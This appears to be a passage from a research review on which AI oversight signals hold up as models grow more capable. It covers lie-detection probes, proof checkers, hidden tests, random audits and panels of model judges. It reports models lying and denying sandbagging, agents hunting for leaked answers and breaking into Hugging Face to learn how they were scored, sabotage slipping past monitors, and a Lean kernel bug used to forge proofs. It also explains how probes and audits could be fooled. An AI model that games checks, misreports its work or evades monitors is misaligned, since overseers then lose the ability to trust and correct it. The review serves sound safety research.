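Researchers usually obtain lies by telling a model to lie, but developers are more worried about lies that a model learned to tell in training. Cooney and colleagues tested probes, which use a model's internal activations to detect lies, on both kinds. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. One probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on models trained to lie. The score of another probe, which reads the activations as the model answers a question about whether it lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

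Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven models of this kind and their own Bird Labs model. Their probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. Its median was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for both of the earlier probes in the study by Cooney and colleagues. More varied training data and larger probes therefore seem to help. But a much simpler method, which asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", also had a median of 0.91.

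Probes have tended to work better on more capable models, while reasoning traces have recently become less informative. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend across 31 models, but only for prompted lies. It is not known whether the trend holds for lies that a model learns in training.

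### Obtaining true examples of deception

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the examples labelled deceptive from the others, so its usefulness depends on whether those labels are correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the reliably labelled examples they need. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, without planning to change what they believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise be following a reflex. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be acting. Some prompts also change what a model appears to believe, so that its false statement is sincere.

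The best evidence of a lie would be proof that the model believes the opposite of what it says. But proving this is already a form of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues point out, so researchers can test probes only on lies that some other method can reveal. Their study used reasoning traces to verify beliefs, so it would have excluded a model that never wrote its belief down. One model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French and gave her gender as the reason in its trace. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

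Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided the question of intent by labelling false statements. Most of their examples contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool result. They estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they used another language model to check the labels. The approach leaves out statements that are true but misleading, which are an effective way to deceive.

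Uncertain labels also make failures hard to interpret. One of the eight models had learned to underperform at mathematics and deny it, and the probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. If the model did not know that it underperformed until it saw the example, its earlier denials were not lies, and the probe may have been right about them.

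### When activations are hard to forge

The case for probes is that a model does not normally control its activations the way it controls its words. Ordinary training rewards what the model writes or does, and the activations are a by-product. To fool a probe, the model would have to lie while producing the activation pattern of an honest statement, and training creates no pressure to learn this if the pattern never affects the reward.

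This argument is strongest when developers keep the probe out of training altogether. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a probe may teach a model to avoid detection. Using the probe to choose between models carries a similar risk. If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, the choice favours both honest versions and versions the probe cannot read. A developer can reduce the risk by using a second probe only for the final check.

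Keeping the probe separate does not help if the model has no internal sign of deception to find. A model that fabricates a tool result out of habit may not represent the result as false, and the probe that Wen and colleagues applied to misleading programs did little better than guessing. Training can also confuse a probe, by accident or on purpose. In the sandbagging game, one team gave its honest models odd habits that set off false alarms.

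Researchers also have not established how probes perform against a capable model that is trying to evade them. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models against the detectors. They also note that a model might recognise a test of a lie detector and lie in an obvious way, saving subtler lies for real use, which would make the measured detection rate a forged signal.

Only people with access to a model's internals can read its activations. For a closed model, that usually means the developer, so outsiders who read that a probe found nothing must trust the developer's account of how it built the probe and whether it used the probe in training.

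## Which checks hold up as models become more capable?

Five questions help to show how well any oversight signal will hold up against a more capable model:

- **Does its validity depend on the model's honesty?** An agent's claim that a program passed its tests is only as good as the agent's reporting. Running the tests again gives the same result whatever the agent wrote.
- **Can the model write to the channel?** An agent writes its own summary. It normally cannot write to the harness's log, unless it gains extra access.
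- **Is checking easier than faking?** Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes. Finding a subtle error in a long report can take longer than writing the report.
- **Does training use the signal?** If a model earns a reward for passing a check, training also reinforces any way of fooling it.
- **How wide is the specification gap?** This is the difference between what a check verifies and what people wanted to know. A test suite shows that a program works on certain inputs, but its users want it to work on all of them.

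Some checks do well on the first three questions because no one has to trust the model. Machine-checked proof is the clearest example.

### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. A small part of the program, the kernel, does this check. Both the statement and the proof must be in a formal language, such as Lean or Rocq. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again.

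Machines can also check proofs that are far too long for people to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recounts an attempt to check this proof independently. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided.

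### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and has no valid proof, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number is both, so the statement would be true and very easy to prove, but we would learn nothing about Fermat's equation from the proof.

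A proof can also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Xena has no reason to expect problems in the other papers, but by mid-November nobody had systematically compared their formal and written statements.

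The comparison can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, and so impossible to prove.

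The specification gap depends on what the reader wants to know. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A disproof needs only one space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one such space, while the papers claim there are infinitely many. The Lean proof therefore addresses the conjecture but not the broader claim.

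### Proofs about software

A proof about software shows that a program has a stated property, such as never crashing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic took existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails, and turned their expected outcomes into formal statements. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

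EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. This is a much stronger guarantee than a fuzz test provides, since a fuzz test tries only some of those inputs. But the proofs assume a particular model of the processor and operating system, and they do not rule out other bugs, such as a library returning a wrong answer that none of the test's assertions catches.

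The gap between the specification and the intended behavior can be much wider when a model writes the specification as well as the program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least 0, the verifier accepts a program that always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

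Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that wrote verified programs for simple coding problems. The programs were in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated any condition the result had to meet, and only 1.9% stated one that referred to a separate specification.

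Most of these programs still worked, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests. The verifier had also proved some properties of them, such as that they would finish running. The earlier system's prompt did not ask for conditions on the result, so the low figures reflect its design more than the model's ability. But someone who saw only the 99.1% figure might think the verifier had proved that the programs did what they were supposed to do.

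The researchers' own system requires every verified component to refer to its specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the tests or in translating the programs into another language could also contribute.

Testing whether a specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones can reveal that it is weak. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, a specification requiring only that the result be at least 0 would fail, because it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. Vempaty and colleagues ran this check and others on 1,316 verified programs that had passed their hidden tests, and only 535 (40.7%) passed every check.

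People also write faulty specifications. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that one of the formal specifications at Cryspen, which makes cryptographic software, computed a different function from the official encryption standard it was meant to describe. The error reportedly dated from August 2024. The project's status page listed the relevant code as verified, although the developers had told the proof tool to accept that part without checking it. Symbolic Software is in dispute with Cryspen, so this is one side's account.

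Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the evidence from Xena and Vempaty and colleagues supports their argument.

### Errors in the checker

A checker can also contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. He produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. The developers say they issued a fix an hour after receiving the bug report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

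A second checker makes this kind of forgery harder but not impossible. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. Capable models can also help defenders find bugs. Lean's September release notes list fixes for three more kernel problems that adversarial testing with AI had found.

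### Held-out tests

Proving a program correct is often impractical because nobody can state formally what it should do, so developers more often run it on test cases. An agent that can see the tests can write a program that passes them without doing the wider task. Developers therefore keep some tests hidden and run them after the agent submits its work.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between agents' scores on visible tests, which exercise each feature of a program separately, and hidden tests, which combine the same features as a real user might. All the leading agents came close to the maximum score on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Smaller models had larger gaps, so greater ability helps, but developers are also giving agents larger projects.

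*SpecBench* treats the gap between visible and hidden test results as a measure of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that a program can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an honest mistake. The cause matters for understanding the model, but in either case the visible tests are misleading for someone deciding whether to use the program.

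*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides more direct evidence that agents look for shortcuts. Gui gave leading models difficult programming problems in an environment where he had removed every way to find the answers. Nearly all the models still searched for answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. This fits the earlier program-repair example, where faking was most advantageous when honest work rarely succeeded. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. Hidden tests are therefore useful only if the agent cannot reach them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for information about how their work would be scored.

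The number and choice of hidden tests also matter. A program that works on 90% of inputs has a 73% chance of passing three randomly chosen tests, but only a 0.5% chance of passing 50. A program that fails on one input in a million would pass 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. Tests therefore expose common faults but usually miss rare ones, including a fault that someone has hidden behind an unusual input. A proof that covers every input excludes rare faults too, provided that its specification rules them out.

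Like probes, hidden tests lose value if a developer trains on their results or uses them to choose between versions of a model, so the final check needs new tests.

### Real-world outcomes

The most direct check is whether the work achieved its purpose, such as whether a passenger can board the flight that an agent reported booking. To fake this outcome, the agent would have to change what happens at the airport, which is much harder than writing a false message. The specification gap is also small, because the outcome is often what people cared about.

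But outcomes can take a long time to appear. Anthropic reports that the 123 libraries contained bugs that had gone unnoticed for years while people used the software. If a serious fault takes six months to appear and a developer releases a new model every two months, three more models may have the same fault before anyone notices it.

It also takes many runs to rule out rare failures. If an agent causes a serious failure in one run out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will pass without one. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the failure is irreversible, such as the release of stolen data, the first reliable evidence may come only after the harm is done.

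Because of the risk of measurement tampering, someone also has to observe the outcome by a route the agent cannot alter.

### Random audits

Nobody can check every output thoroughly, but a developer can select some at random and examine them closely. Suppose there are k forgeries, the developer audits a share a of all the outputs, and the auditor recognises a share r of the forgeries they examine. The chance of catching at least one is approximately

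1 − (1 − ar)^k

With 100 forgeries among 10,000 outputs, a 2% audit covers 200 outputs. Each forgery has a 98% chance of not being selected, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table shows how this changes with the number of forgeries and the auditor's skill.

| Forgeries among 10,000 outputs | Chance of catching at least one if the auditor recognises all of them | Chance if the auditor recognises half |
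|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

Audits can reveal a frequent problem but are unlikely to stop a single disastrous act. If there are 100 forgeries, even a perfect auditor catches only two on average. The audit is mainly useful as a warning that prompts the developer to examine the rest.

An audit can also deter forgery, but the penalty has to be large. In the program-repair example, honest work earned an average reward of 0.6. If auditing 2% of repairs were the only way to catch a fake, faking would earn 0.98 − 0.02c, where c is the penalty. Honest work would earn more only if the penalty were above 19 times the reward for a successful repair, or 39 times if the auditor recognised only half the fakes it checked.

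These calculations assume that the forger cannot predict which outputs the developer will audit and that the auditor has better evidence than the agent's own account.

### Combining checks

Two imperfect checks can be much better than one when their errors are independent. If each misses 10% of forgeries, only 1% get past both. But suppose a person and a monitoring model both read the same summary, which the agent wrote. If the summary leaves out the evidence of misbehaviour, neither can find it, and as many as 10% of forgeries may get past both.

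Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If each check misses a share m and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Studies have measured this correlation in language models that judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average of 0.206 among ten judges that compared pairs of answers, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.391 among nine judges on a different task. The table applies these figures to two hypothetical checks that each miss 10% of forgeries.

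| Correlation between errors | Forgeries that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.206 | 2.9% |
| 0.391 | 4.5% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% |

The correlation also limits the value of a larger panel. A panel of k judges provides about as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the nine to about 2.2. If ρ is the correlation between judges' errors, adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 for the nine judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

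Choosing more varied models helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Some of these apparent errors may come from items on which human raters disagreed, where the human labels may themselves be wrong.

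Shared errors are a particular problem when one model supervises another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

Combining checks works better when they use different evidence. Hidden tests caught faults that proofs had missed in verified programs, because the tests did not rely on the same specification. Separate records from OpenAI and Hugging Face provided stronger evidence about the July attack than two summaries of one log would have.

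### Are layers of imperfect checks enough?

Developers can layer checks so that a model has to defeat all of them at once, which means no single signal has to be reliable on its own. In OpenAI's tests, for instance, GPT-6 Astra's sabotage sometimes escaped a monitor given only the model's reasoning trace, but almost never escaped one given everything.

The opposing view is that any check a model can influence will fail under enough pressure. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* argues that this applies even to proof checkers, because rewarding an agent for satisfying a flawed checker will teach it to exploit the flaws. The post adds that a model trained to defeat both Lean's kernel and a developer's monitors could probably fool many people too.

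How well checks hold up depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a set of checks catches 99% of forgeries. If the developer stops the model the first time the checks catch a forgery, the model has only about a 1% chance of getting one through before then. But if training continues regardless, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success. The missed 1% may also be a particular kind of forgery that the checks never catch, in which case training can make that kind more frequent and so lower the detection rate.

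Layered checks are therefore more convincing as protection for a model in use than as a reward in training, provided people act on the alarms. In the July incident, a security tool raised an alert before the attack, but testing continued. The argument from pressure is strongest for signals that the model writes itself and that training rewards. It is weaker for a proof of a statement that people chose, because the model can cheat only by finding a flaw in the checker, which developers can repair. But if the model can choose the statement, it can get a valid proof accepted without doing what people wanted.

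### Ranking the signals

The table ranks the main signals from hardest to easiest to forge. The order is approximate because how hard a signal is to forge depends on what the forger can access.

| Signal | Forging cost | Main assumptions | Trend as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Very high if people choose the statement, low if the model can weaken it | The statement captures what people want, and the checker has no exploitable bug | Proofs are getting cheaper, so errors in specifications matter more |
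| Digital signature on a record | Very high without the key | The key is secure, and the signer received true information | The cryptography holds, but agents with access to keys can sign false claims |
| Real-world outcome | High | Someone measures the outcome independently and in time | Still strong, but often slower than the release of new models |
| Tool log with hashes stored elsewhere | High for old entries, lower for new ones if the agent controls the tools | Entries were true and complete when the harness recorded them | Weaker where agents can gain more access |
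| Held-out executed tests | Moderate to high | The agent cannot reach the tests, and they cover the intended use | Better models have smaller gaps, but larger projects widen them |
| Random audit by people | Moderate, depending on the auditor's skill | The model cannot predict the selection, and the auditor has independent evidence | Harder as outputs become longer and more persuasive |
| Probe of internal activations | Uncertain | The model represents its deception internally, and training does not use the probe | Better at detecting lies that models are told to tell, unclear for lies learned in training |
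| Panel of model judges | Low to moderate | The judges make different errors | Shared errors persist across model families |
| Text watermark | Moderate to add falsely, low to remove | The model applies a watermark, and the text is long and lightly edited | Spoofing is getting easier |
| Reasoning trace | Low to moderate, and higher for tasks that need long written reasoning | The model needs the trace and does not control what it reveals | Weaker in GPT-6 Astra, with smaller changes reported for other models |
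| Low score on a test of dangerous abilities, or good conduct during a test | Low | The model is trying its best, or would behave the same outside the test | Weaker, as models recognise tests and hide deliberate errors better |
| Paid human feedback without further checks | Low | The worker made the judgement | Chatbots make substitution easier, though its measured rate on Prolific has not risen |
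| Agent's own summary or confession | Very low | The model is honest and knows what it did | Training can make false accounts more convincing, or reward honest ones |
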